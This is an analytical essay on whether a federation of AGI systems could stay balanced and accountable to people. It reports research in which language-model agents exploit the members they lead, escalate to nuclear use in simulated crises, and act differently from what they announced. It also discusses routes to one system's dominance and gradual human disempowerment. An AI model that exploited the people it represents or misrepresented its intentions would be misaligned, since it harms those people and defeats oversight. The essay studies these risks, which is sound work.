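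Permanent retaliation is also dangerous if the systems make mistakes. If there were a 2% chance in each round that one system wrongly concluded the other had been careless, the chance of avoiding a permanent breakdown for 50 rounds would be about 36%. Retaliating for only two rounds would let the systems recover, but they would then take care only if *δ* were at least 0.62.

The threat of retaliation can't keep the systems careful if they care only about beating each other. Two careful designs and two careless ones would both leave them tied, so they would lose nothing if retaliation made both careless. Hammond and colleagues ask whether training AI agents on relative performance makes them more prone to conflict than training them on absolute performance. A federation would be wise to assume that it does, and to avoid rewarding members for outdoing one another.

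### Why capable systems might fail to reach a deal

Fighting usually wastes resources, so two sides that could predict the result should both prefer to settle. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100 points, and each would lose 10 points' worth of resources in a fight. If they are equally strong, each expects 40 points from a fight (half of 100, minus 10), so both would prefer an even split, which gives each of them 50.

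They might still fight if one side has private information. Suppose B knows its own strength, but A thinks B is equally likely to be weak, with a 30% chance of winning, or strong, with a 70% chance. A weak B would expect 20 points from a fight and would accept an offer of 20. A strong B would want 60. If A offers 60, B always accepts and A keeps 40. If A offers 20, it keeps 80 when B is weak and expects 20 from the fight when B is strong, for an average of 50. So A makes the low offer, and the two sides fight half the time. B can't prevent this by saying it is strong, because a weak B would say the same thing.

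Even if both sides know everything, they may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose B has a 70% chance of winning a war today, but in five years A will have that 70% chance. B can expect 60 points if it fights now. If it waits, A will be able to insist on at least 60, leaving B with at most 40. Both would do better than fighting if A let B keep 65 permanently, but B has little reason to believe A would honor such a promise once it is stronger. Some historians explain the First World War partly this way. On their account, Germany feared Russia's growing power, and Russia could not credibly promise not to use it.

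The power to commit can cause fights too. If A and B are equally strong and only A locks itself into refusing any share below 55, B does better to accept 45 than to fight for an expected 40. But if B does the same, they must fight because their demands add up to 110. Each therefore has a reason to commit first, perhaps before it has thought carefully. Hammond and colleagues call this a "commitment race". They also warn that believable promises can help extortionists. For example, victims of ransomware are more likely to pay if the attacker can prove that payment will restore their files.

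Automatic threats are believable because nobody can easily stop them. The Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack disabled its leaders. The system might have deterred an attack, but there would have been little chance to reverse a launch triggered by a false alarm. Keeping a person in charge doesn't always help. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people aboard. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system.

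### Could AI systems make more reliable promises?

A government can't show its rivals how it will decide next year, but an AI system could in principle let others read its code. In the race game, each side could submit a program that is careful if the other program is an exact copy of it and careless otherwise. If both submit this program, each gets 3. A side that submits anything else faces a careless opponent and gets at most 2, so neither has a reason to switch. This works even if they play only once.

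The rule is too fragile for real use, because changing one character of code would stop the systems cooperating. They would need to recognise that a different program will also keep its promises. Each would also need proof that the code it read is the code that will run, and that the owner can't replace it later. Secure hardware might provide some of that proof, but today's language models are too hard to interpret for this kind of mutual inspection to work. Hammond and colleagues report that it has no practical applications so far.

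Systems could instead run copies of each other in simulated disputes to see whether the copies keep agreements. This requires no understanding of the code, but it works only if the copies can't tell a simulation from a real dispute. Two very similar systems might cooperate even without such tests. If A thinks B will make the same choice with probability *p*, then care is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A, and carelessness is worth 2*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Care is better when *p* is above 75%. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since A's choice doesn't cause B's.

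AI inspectors look more practical. B might refuse to show A its weapons because A could copy them or learn their weaknesses. Both sides could let an AI system inspect the weapons, report only B's chance of winning, and delete everything else it learned, whereas a human inspector couldn't choose to forget. If A knew B's strength, it could offer a weak B 20 and a strong B 60, and they wouldn't need to fight. A's average payoff would rise from 50 to 60, and B would lose nothing. But both sides would have to trust the inspector's hardware and developer, and would need a way to confirm that it had deleted what it saw.

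A federation would probably have to limit the promises its members can make. It could allow a member to prove that it will stop pumping if the others stop, but ban automatic retaliation that people can't cancel. Some danger would remain, because the tools that help systems keep agreements with each other would also help them collude.

### Failure without a culprit

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) that a catastrophe could happen without any single system causing it. In his main story, companies adopt AI management tools because companies without them lose business. The tools take over more and more work, and the companies trade mostly with each other, too quickly for people to follow. The companies gradually use up things that people need but machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland. By the time people are certain of the problem,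 they depend on the companies too much to stop them.

In this story, replacing one company's AI with a kinder one would make little difference, because competition would push the kinder system aside or force it to behave like the others. The usual search for a badly aligned system could therefore miss competition as the cause. Hammond and colleagues similarly warn that aligning each AI system with the people it works for doesn't prevent conflict if those people have different interests.

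The 2010 "flash crash" shows on a small scale how automated systems can produce an outcome that none of them aimed at. The American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes as trading programs reacted to price changes and to each other. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs worsened the crash but didn't start it. The market had a body that could halt trading, whereas Critch's scenario requires competition to continue for years without any government stopping it. Such inaction seems less likely when the harm is as visible as a water shortage than when it is slower or subtler. But governments also compete with each other, and each may hesitate to restrain its own companies first. Binding rules across the whole federation would address Critch's worry better than well-behaved members.

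### Contracts, mediators and reputations

In 2024, a test called GovSim had groups of language-model agents share a fishery, a pasture or the right to pollute. The best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Those models are now old, and researchers have since tested arrangements that might help newer ones.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model in four games. One is the race game with a point subtracted from every payoff. In another, three players each decide whether to put a point into a shared pot, which grows by half before they divide it equally. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points and tried every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

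They compared playing alone with several arrangements:

- **Repetition** kept the same players together, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- **Reputation** gave players new partners every round but showed them each partner's record.
- **Mediation** let players hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan. In the race game, it could be careful for both players if both delegated, and careless for a player who delegated alone.
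- **Contracts** let players agree on payments that depended on what they did. If a careless player had to pay a careful one 2 points, for example, being careless would no longer pay.

The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. The last column comes from a calculation in which models that scored well became more common, as they might if users switched to them.

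| Arrangement | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records too | 23% | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without an arrangement, competition drove out the more cooperative models. With repetition, mediation or contracts, cooperating became the best way to earn points, so competition drove out the models that cooperated badly. This is encouraging for a federation of self-interested members, which would need good rules more than good intentions. But good rules don't guarantee cooperation, because everyone refusing to cooperate remained a stable outcome in theory under every arrangement.

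The results for reputation were weak. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record, and more information about the past made them less cooperative. A public record of each member's behaviour might therefore do little to encourage cooperation in a federation whose members often deal with new partners. It is unclear why the models reacted this way, though long histories may have confused them.

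The contracts worked partly because the software always made the payments. An AGI that lost a dispute over a river might refuse to pay, and someone would have to force it to. Enforcement also mattered in the market test in *Institutional AI*, where a written prohibition did little until penalties backed it.

Better models may need such arrangements more. Without any arrangement, GPT-4o, the oldest model tested, cooperated about half the time in most of the games, while the newer models almost never cooperated. In the fee-sharing simulations by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol exploited its group's members more often than the smaller GPT-6 Luna did in identical situations.

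### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95% of the games. For each model, the table gives the share of its games in which it reached each level of escalation.

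| Model | Nuclear threats or preparations | Tactical nuclear weapons used | Threats of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. The most peaceful choice any of them made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of actions. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance.

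The simulation had all the causes of bargaining failure. The models' actions matched their announcements only about 70% of the time. Claude usually did what it had announced when little was at stake, but often went further once the crisis turned nuclear. The simulation also occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began with such an accident, though it had already chosen extreme actions.

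GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one, and its win rate rose from 0% to 75%. This fits the theory that cooperation breaks down when the end is near, but the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. A federation could reduce the danger by avoiding fixed expiry dates for agreements.

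These results probably overstate how aggressive the models would be as advisers. Payne's games had winners and losers, which made relative position matter, and 21 games are a small sample. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much more restraint when they asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend one of several actions in 151 scenarios. The models gave about 380,000 answers, including variations and repeats. In crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. But these were single multiple-choice questions with no opponent to respond, so they couldn't show how a crisis might escalate.

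The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others. A federation member that behaved like this would be hard to bargain with, because its rivals couldn't predict its behaviour even if they knew its goals. The models also recommended nuclear threats or strikes more often when they advised North Korea (31% of answers on average) than when they advised the United States (10%). Some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual policies.

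On arms control, GLM-4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to cooperate about 70% of the time, while GPT-5.2 chose to cooperate in 56% of its answers. But the question offered only those two choices. When Jensen and colleagues let the models reject both in a small follow-up, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Some of the original refusals may therefore have occurred because the models couldn't choose a conditional deal. A federation could offer its members such deals, but it would need inspectors who could tell whether each side had met the conditions.

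## Would the balance last if one system pulled ahead?

Contracts, inspectors and penalties work only if the members that want to keep the rules are together stronger than any member that might break them. A system powerful enough to defeat all the others combined could keep or ignore its promises as it liked. Supporters of an AGI federation therefore need a reason to think no member will become that powerful, or a way to prevent it.

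### What holds a balance of power together

According to balance-of-power theory in international relations, states stay independent by preventing any one of them from becoming strong enough to dominate the rest. When one state becomes threatening, the others can "balance" by allying against it or "bandwagon" by siding with it. Each may also do nothing and hope that others will resist.

Suppose one member of a federation has 40% of the power and four others have 15% each. Together the four have 60% and can restrain the leader. But if one of them changes sides, the leader's alliance has 55%, so the leader could offer that member a great deal and still gain. A member that expects another to change sides has a reason to switch first, while the leader still needs it. Weaker members are more likely to join forces against the leader if they can win together, trust each other, and all expect to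 suffer under the leader. If resistance looks hopeless, or the leader threatens only some of them, siding with the leader may be safer.

Balances of power among states have a mixed record. The historian A. J. P. Taylor credited the balance of power with Europe's long periods of peace between 1848 and 1914, but the same system ended in the First World War. The political scientist William Wohlforth and eight colleagues pointed to eight cases outside modern Europe in which states failed to stop a rising power, such as Assyria, Rome or the Chinese state of Qin. They concluded that one power is likely to dominate if it can absorb and run what it conquers and no new powers can enter from outside.

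AI could be worse than ancient empires on the first condition. Rome had to govern conquered provinces through officials who might rebel, but an AI system that seized a rival's data centre might just run more copies of itself there. The second condition is more promising, because a new company with enough chips and money can still train a competitive system.

### Copying, improving and merging

Critics of AI checks and balances argue that checks and balances work on people only because individuals are weak. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and clerks, who may refuse orders, and rivals usually notice the recruiting. An AI system could do that work with copies of itself. It could also improve itself or merge with another system.

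Copying is probably the easiest of these to manage. Copies need chips and electricity, which outsiders can measure. If every member can copy itself, the advantage goes to whoever has the most chips.

Two allied AI systems might merge by training a single successor to pursue both their goals. This would make their alliance more dangerous because neither could then withdraw, whereas human allies keep separate armies and can leave. The systems would first have to trust each other with the successor's training, which is difficult when systems are as hard to interpret as today's. A federation could require approval for mergers, as competition authorities do for companies.

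Self-improvement is the hardest to limit, because a system that gets better at AI research can use that ability to get better still.

### How a small difference in growth adds up

Suppose capability is scored so that one system with a score of 2 counts for as much as two systems with a score of 1. Five member systems each start at 1. One doubles its score every 4 months, and the other four double theirs every 5 months. After *t* months, the leader has 2^(*t*/4) and the others together have 4 × 2^(*t*/5). These are equal when *t*/4 = 2 + *t*/5, so the leader matches the other four combined after 40 months.

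| Months | Leader | Each rival | Four rivals together | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| 20 | 32 | 16 | 64 | 33% |
| 40 | 1,024 | 256 | 1,024 | 50% |
| 60 | 32,768 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 67% |

Adding members doesn't help much. With eight rivals instead of four, the leader would equal all of them combined after 60 months. A smaller difference in growth rates helps more, because if the four rivals doubled every 4.5 months, the leader would need 72 months to equal them combined.

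A leader can also become dominant without extending its lead in time, if progress speeds up for every system. Suppose four rivals each stay exactly 4 months behind the leader. If capability doubles every 4 months, the leader is twice as capable as each rival, but the four together are twice as capable as the leader. If capability doubles every month, the same lag makes the leader 2⁴ = 16 times as capable as each rival and four times as capable as all four combined. The leader overtakes the four equal rivals' combined capability once it is more than two doublings ahead.

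In the first case, the rivals' lag grows from nothing to 10 months by month 40, because each rival needs 50 months to reach the 1,024 that the leader reaches in 40. In the second case, the lag never changes, so a federation that measured only how many months behind the others were would get no warning.

### How long leads have lasted so far

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. No model since has led for as long as 100 days. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the lead, holding it for a median of about seven weeks.

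Those figures make the contest look slightly more open than it was, because they count models instead of companies. OpenAI's o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro led in turn in 2025, so OpenAI was ahead for more than five months before Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook it. Epoch also counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

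Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. The lag varies by skill and is six to seven months for cybersecurity, according to an October 2026 data insight listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

So far, leads have been short, and even models that anyone can download have stayed within months of the best. But a four-month lag is safe only while capability grows slowly, and companies may have better models than they release.

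### Is AI research speeding itself up?

The strongest evidence comes from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, which included access to confidential research and unreleased models. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark results have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR was confident that the change wasn't caused by faster growth in the computing power used to train models. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, but called that figure uncertain. By these estimates, progress without that help would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

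According to the 80,000 Hours podcast transcript *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. METR also saw test scores for three internal models that were better than any the public had seen, so public rankings can miss part of a company's lead.

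Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", roughly double the earlier rate. Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that it already has. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the investigation, adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

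Whether it will compound is a separate question. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiply three quantities to find out whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips:

- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows (about 1, so they grow at the same rate)
- how much each extra point on Epoch's index raises research effort
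- how many index points better algorithms bring (about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency)

Acceleration sustains itself if each index point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and Claude had gained about 16 points since the release of its coding tool. That implies a productivity gain of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). To reach 15% per point, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high.

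They published this estimate in September 2026, before METR's report, and they expect the value of each point to be rising. They also list reasons progress might slow, such as a shortage of chips for experiments or diminishing returns once AI has found the easy improvements. But METR found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks over the next year.

The two findings can both be right. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that progress can be fast without being self-amplifying, for example when a company spends more. Progress can also become self-amplifying before anyone notices a change in speed. METR's report is good evidence that AI is making research faster at one company, but weaker evidence that each improvement will bring a larger one.

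A single speed-up could upset a federation if only one member had it. Suppose five equal members all double their capability every 5 months, and one then starts improving 1.9 times as fast. It would equal the other four combined after about 11 months. But Anthropic's rivals are probably speeding up too. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. If every leading company speeds up together, the more likely danger is that a lag of the same number of months will matter much more.

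### Why the highest score is not the most power

A slightly less capable system can do more work than its rival if it has many more chips. Cunningham and colleagues represent the effective workforce of AI researchers as *K* × *C*^*γ*, where *K* is the computing power available to run them and *C* is their capability. If a system is *s* points ahead on Epoch's index, its lead is equivalent to multiplying *K* by e^(*γs*). Older estimates of *γ* range from 0.15 to 0.3, so an 8-point lead is equivalent to having between 3.3 and 11 times as much computing power. A rival with twelve times the chips could make up for that lead, at least on work that many copies can share. The difference between GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 in June was equivalent to having less than 10% more chips.

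Power also depends on what a system controls. In the dry valley, the fishing town's system might have the best benchmark scores, but if the farmers' system runs the pumps, it can drain the groundwater however well the town's system argues against it. A system with average scores could also be dangerous if it managed the electricity grid or had a president's trust.

Benchmarks also mostly cover tasks that are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in fields where work is easy to check, such as software and mathematics, than across the whole economy. A system could therefore pull far ahead in programming while remaining ordinary at diplomacy or running a factory. Its lead in programming might still be decisive if it could use that skill to break into everyone else's computers. A federation would need to compare members separately on each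 of their most dangerous abilities, as well as on their chips, money and access to important infrastructure.

### Capping computing power

A federation could limit how much computing power each member uses, but a cap on only the training of new models might do little to hold back a leader. At the estimated 6.5 index points for every 2.7-fold increase in computing power, halving a leader's training compute would lower its score by 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points. That is little more than half the gap between the best closed and open-weight models, and the leader could make up the loss with better algorithms.

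A cap on all computing power would restrict the leader more. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its products. A shortage of chips could slow the search for better algorithms by limiting experiments, and would limit how many copies of a system could work at once.

Capping the leading system would also slow its useful work. If it were designing cancer drugs, patients would wait longer for them. The cap could also help a rival outside the federation overtake its members. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic similarly argues that a pause by one company would only change who leads, and proposes a verifiable mechanism that would cover several companies and countries. Even if someone had the authority to impose a cap,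 it could protect today's leaders by keeping new competitors out. A lack of new competitors is one of the conditions under which a single power tends to dominate.

### Sharing advances

Members could instead share what they discover, so that none stays far behind. If capability doubled every month and sharing cut the lag from four months to one, the leader would be twice as capable as each rival instead of 16 times as capable. But a company that must give its discoveries away has less reason to fund research, and members that learn from each other would probably become more alike and share more faults. Sharing also gives dangerous abilities to the least careful member.

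Sharing improvements could also speed up everyone's progress. Suppose two laboratories each make an improvement of 1 unit, and each improvement leads to another 0.7 units in the same laboratory's next round of research, after allowing for problems getting harder. Without sharing, each laboratory's gains shrink from 1 to 0.7 to 0.49 over successive rounds. If each laboratory also gains 0.4 units from the other's improvement, the gains grow from 1 to 1.1 to 1.21. Burtsev proves the general version of this result, in which a group of laboratories becomes self-amplifying even though none of them would be alone.

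In one of Burtsev's simulations, three laboratories that shared little took about 6.1 years to get from AGI to superintelligence. Three that shared a lot took 2.8 years, even with 20% less research effort. He chose the numbers for illustration, so they aren't forecasts. But they show a tradeoff, because sharing could keep the members equal but give people less time to adapt to what the members can do.

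A federation might share only defensive tools, or let members use the leader's system without giving them a copy. But defensive and offensive knowledge are often hard to separate, and the leader can withdraw access to its system at any time.

### Making defence stronger

If defending were much easier than attacking, a member could fall behind and still be safe. Suppose a leader needed three times the combined strength of its rivals to defeat them. In the race where it doubles every 4 months and they double every 5, it would need about 72 months to gain that lead, instead of 40. But if capability doubled every month and the rivals were 4 months behind, the leader would already have four times their combined strength, so the defenders' advantage would not protect them.

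Software currently offers little reason to expect such an advantage for defenders. *Open-weight models* lists a report from October 2026 in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. The published fixes revealed where the weaknesses were, and GLM 5.3 wasn't even one of the most capable models. Faster updates would help, but a hospital may have good reasons to test an update before installing it.

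Strong defences also protect members that break the rules. If nobody can interfere with a member's computers, nobody can switch it off when it starts pumping out all the valley's water.

Any of these remedies would have to start early. If the federation needed a year to agree on a cap in the race that takes 40 months, it would have to begin by month 28, when the leader had about 40% of the total capability. If capability doubled every month, every system would become about 4,000 times as capable during that year. Members would do better to agree in advance on a cap that takes effect when anyone's research speeds up sharply, even though it would sometimes slow down a member whose speedup was only temporary.

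## Would people keep authority over systems that act for them?

People could lose control of a federation even if it kept its members roughly equal and held them to their agreements. In the dry valley, the systems for the farmers, the city and the fishing town might share the water by a formula that none of them breaks. If residents later wanted a different formula, they would need some way to make the systems adopt it, and order among the systems doesn't provide one.

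### Fair dealing among AGIs

The Foresight Institute hopes that voluntary cooperation will protect people, because nobody has to accept a deal that leaves them worse off. Critics reply that AGIs might cooperate voluntarily with each other and still treat people the way an unchecked government would. The AGIs could negotiate with each other much faster than with people, and they might be reluctant to sign contracts with anyone who sometimes misses a deadline.

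People could be in a position with AGIs similar to the one cats are in with people. People feed cats and pay for their medical care, so cats do rather well. But people also agree among themselves to neuter cats, and no cat takes part in that decision. AGIs could leave people out in the same way just by settling things with each other first, even if they weren't hostile and didn't plot in secret.

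It is also unclear which dealings count as voluntary. Every computer gives off heat, and enough of them could make the planet too hot to live on comfortably. The people harmed would never have agreed to this, but the AGIs might not ask their permission, just as drivers don't ask permission to emit exhaust fumes.

A weaker group can do well if it has something to offer. Some Amish communities in North America get lower medical fees because they can credibly promise not to sue. But the Amish failed to preserve their way of life in Europe, so their success seems to depend partly on the society around them. People would at least start in a better position than cats or the Amish, because they would write the federation's first rules.

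### Losing authority without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence even if no AI system ever tried to take it. People influence economies and governments openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence because economies and governments can't run without them. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have money, which most of them earn by working.

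Governments depend on people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police. If AI did most of this work, elections could continue, but a government would lose much less by ignoring what voters wanted. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and need little from their citizens. The comparison is worrying but not conclusive, since Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy, perhaps because it was already one when it found the oil.

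Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on one institution to correct another could just move the problem. For example, if AI took most jobs, the state could tax AI companies to pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them, and the companies could use their wealth to influence the state.

This could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions exactly. In the valley, the farmers' system might replace farm workers with machines because other valleys had done so, and the city's system might take over the waterworks because it made fewer mistakes. Residents might welcome each change. Twenty years later, they could still vote to dismiss the systems, but nobody in the valley would know how to run the pumps.

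At that point, people might be richer than they are today and merely have less say. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy until people could not afford necessities.

This argument rests on reasoning and history, since nobody has ever seen an economy that could do without people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A shortage of chips or a political backlash could interrupt that progress.

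Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They suggest measuring how many major decisions AI systems make, taxing the revenue AI generates, and limiting what AI systems can own. They expect such limits to be temporary, because a country that adopted them alone would fall behind its rivals. They also suggest AI delegates that could argue for people's interests and keep up with other AI systems. An AGI federation would contain many such delegates, so its value to people would depend on whether the delegates kept acting in people's interests.

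### How large a group can hold its leader to account

The fee-sharing model by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gives an exact answer for one simple case, in which members can punish a leader only by leaving. Each group pays a fee of 1 per round, split equally among its members, including the leader. Every member except the leader also loses 0.6 per round by giving up control of its own decisions. The leader can exploit a member by taking 0.4 from it each round. Members are locked in for five rounds, after which an exploited member always leaves. The game has a 99% chance of continuing after each round.

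A group is worth joining only if it has at least three members, counting the leader. An agent on its own pays the whole fee of 1. A member of a group of *m* pays 1/*m* + 0.6, which is 1.10 in a group of two and 0.93 in a group of three.

The upper limit comes from the leader's temptation. If it exploits one member for five rounds, it can expect to gain

0.4 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴) ≈ 1.96.

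When that member leaves, the leader's share of the fee rises by 1/(*m*(*m* − 1)) in every later round. Allowing for the chance that each of those rounds takes place, the expected loss is

(0.99⁵ + 0.99⁶ + …) / (*m*(*m* − 1)) ≈ 95.1 / (*m*(*m* − 1)).

Exploitation doesn't benefit the leader if this loss is at least 1.96, which requires *m*(*m* − 1) to be at most about 48.5. This product is 42 for a group of seven and 56 for a group of eight, so seven is the largest group in which the threat of leaving deters the leader.

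| Group size | Member's cost per round | Leader's gain from exploiting one member | Leader's loss when that member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.96 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 1.96 | 15.8 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 1.96 | 2.26 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 1.96 | 1.70 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 1.96 | 0.11 |

Members who aren't exploited always save money by moving to a larger group, so the savings that attract them also weaken their control over the leader. An exploited member is always worse off than it would be alone, because 0.6 + 0.4 already equals the full fee.

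If thirty agents all belong to groups of three to seven, there are at least five groups (30/7 is about 4.3) and at most ten (30/3). Each group has one leader, or "centre", so there are also five to ten centres. This is a mathematical reason to prefer several authorities to one, but it shows only that this arrangement is possible, not that agents would choose it.

The general condition is

*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ *ακδ*ᴸ / (*d*(1 − *δ*ᴸ)),

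where *κ* is the fee, *d* is what the leader takes from an exploited member each round, *δ* is the chance of another round, *L* is the number of rounds members are locked in, and *α* is the chance that an exploited member notices and leaves. If *α* falls from 1 to 0.25, the largest accountable group shrinks from seven to four. If members are locked in for 20 rounds instead of five, it shrinks to three.

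Both changes would be likely if the members were people. A farmer might need years to notice that an AI representative had bargained badly, and might never notice if it had also shaped what the farmer wanted. Constituencies could also have millions of members, too many for one person's departure to matter to the representative.

### Ten simulated societies

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested the model in ten simulations, each with 30 agents and 20 periods of five rounds. Every leader and member was an AI agent run by the language model GPT-6 Luna and instructed to maximise its own payoff. None of the agents represented anyone. The instructions called exploitation "alternative treatment", which may have made it seem more acceptable.

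Five simulations began with one leader in charge of everyone. In the other five, each agent began alone and could volunteer to lead or choose whether to join a group.

| | One leader at the start | No leader at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with at least two groups of three to seven | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Share of agents' time spent in groups of that size | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Share of members' time under exploitation, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
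| Leaders' share of the gains from delegation | 104.4% | 91.9% |

Several groups of workable size therefore coexisted in 117 of the 200 periods. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call these groups "viable", but the term refers only to size, and a viable group's leader could still exploit its members. Some groups grew to as many as 14 agents, twice the limit of seven, before they broke up.

For people, the most important result is who kept the gains, meaning what the agents saved compared with each paying the full fee alone. In a group of seven, for example, the agents together save 2.4 per round. An honest leader gets about 36% of this, because it shares the fee without giving up control. If it exploits four of its six members, its share rises to about 102%. A share above 100%, such as this one or 104.4%, means that the members as a whole would be better off alone.

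Delegation left members collectively worse off in four of the five simulations that began with one leader, and better off in all five that began without one. Starting with dispersed authority may therefore help, but ten simulations are few, and leaders took nearly everything even when authority was dispersed at the start. The number of centres would be a poor measure of whether anyone benefits from them.

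Leaders kept exploiting members, even though every exploited member left, because they could often replace those who left. The theory rules out replacement, but in the simulations new members could join, and former members could later regain the option to return. If leaders immediately replaced half of the members they lost, they would expect to lose half as much from each departure, and the largest accountable group would shrink from seven to five.

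A more capable model, GPT-6 Sol, seems to have put more weight on this. Given the same situations, it began new exploitation in 41.8% of cases, compared with 31.8% for Luna. When only Sol chose to exploit, Luna's explanations were mostly about the higher fees that would follow a departure, while Sol's were mostly about the members who would stay or arrive. These explanations may not reveal the real causes of the decisions. Still, it would be unwise to assume that more capable representatives will be more faithful. Even in groups of three to seven, where the theory predicts restraint, Luna began new exploitation in about 21% of cases and Sol in about 31%.

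These agents had no courts or auditors and couldn't organise a walkout. A federation could give people all three. It could also bar a representative from recruiting new constituents for some time after a proven abuse, so that each constituent's departure would again hurt the representative.

### Approval at machine speed

People could try to keep authority by approving each decision the systems make. Suppose the valley's systems make 100,000 decisions a day about valves, prices and repairs. An official who spends five minutes on each decision can review 96 in an eight-hour day, so checking them all would take more than 1,000 officials. A valley that employed them would pay more for water and wait longer for repairs than its neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues expect such competition to push companies to give up close oversight.

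Checking a random 1% would take only about 11 officials. If one decision in 1,000 harmed residents, the sample would include about one of the 100 harmful decisions made each day, so officials would soon notice a recurring fault. But a single decision that poisoned the groundwater would have a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, and finding it afterwards would not undo the contamination.

It would make more sense for people to approve only the few decisions that could do permanent damage. Another AI system would probably have to pick these out of the 100,000, and if it labelled a dangerous decision as routine, no person would see it. People could reduce this risk with fixed rules, such as one that requires an official to approve every decision to add a chemical to the water, however an AI system has labelled it.

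Approval can also become a formality when the person giving it has no independent way to judge the case. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes a British system for detecting welfare fraud that wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims. Claimants had no meaningful way to contest the decisions because the staff they dealt with relied on the system too.

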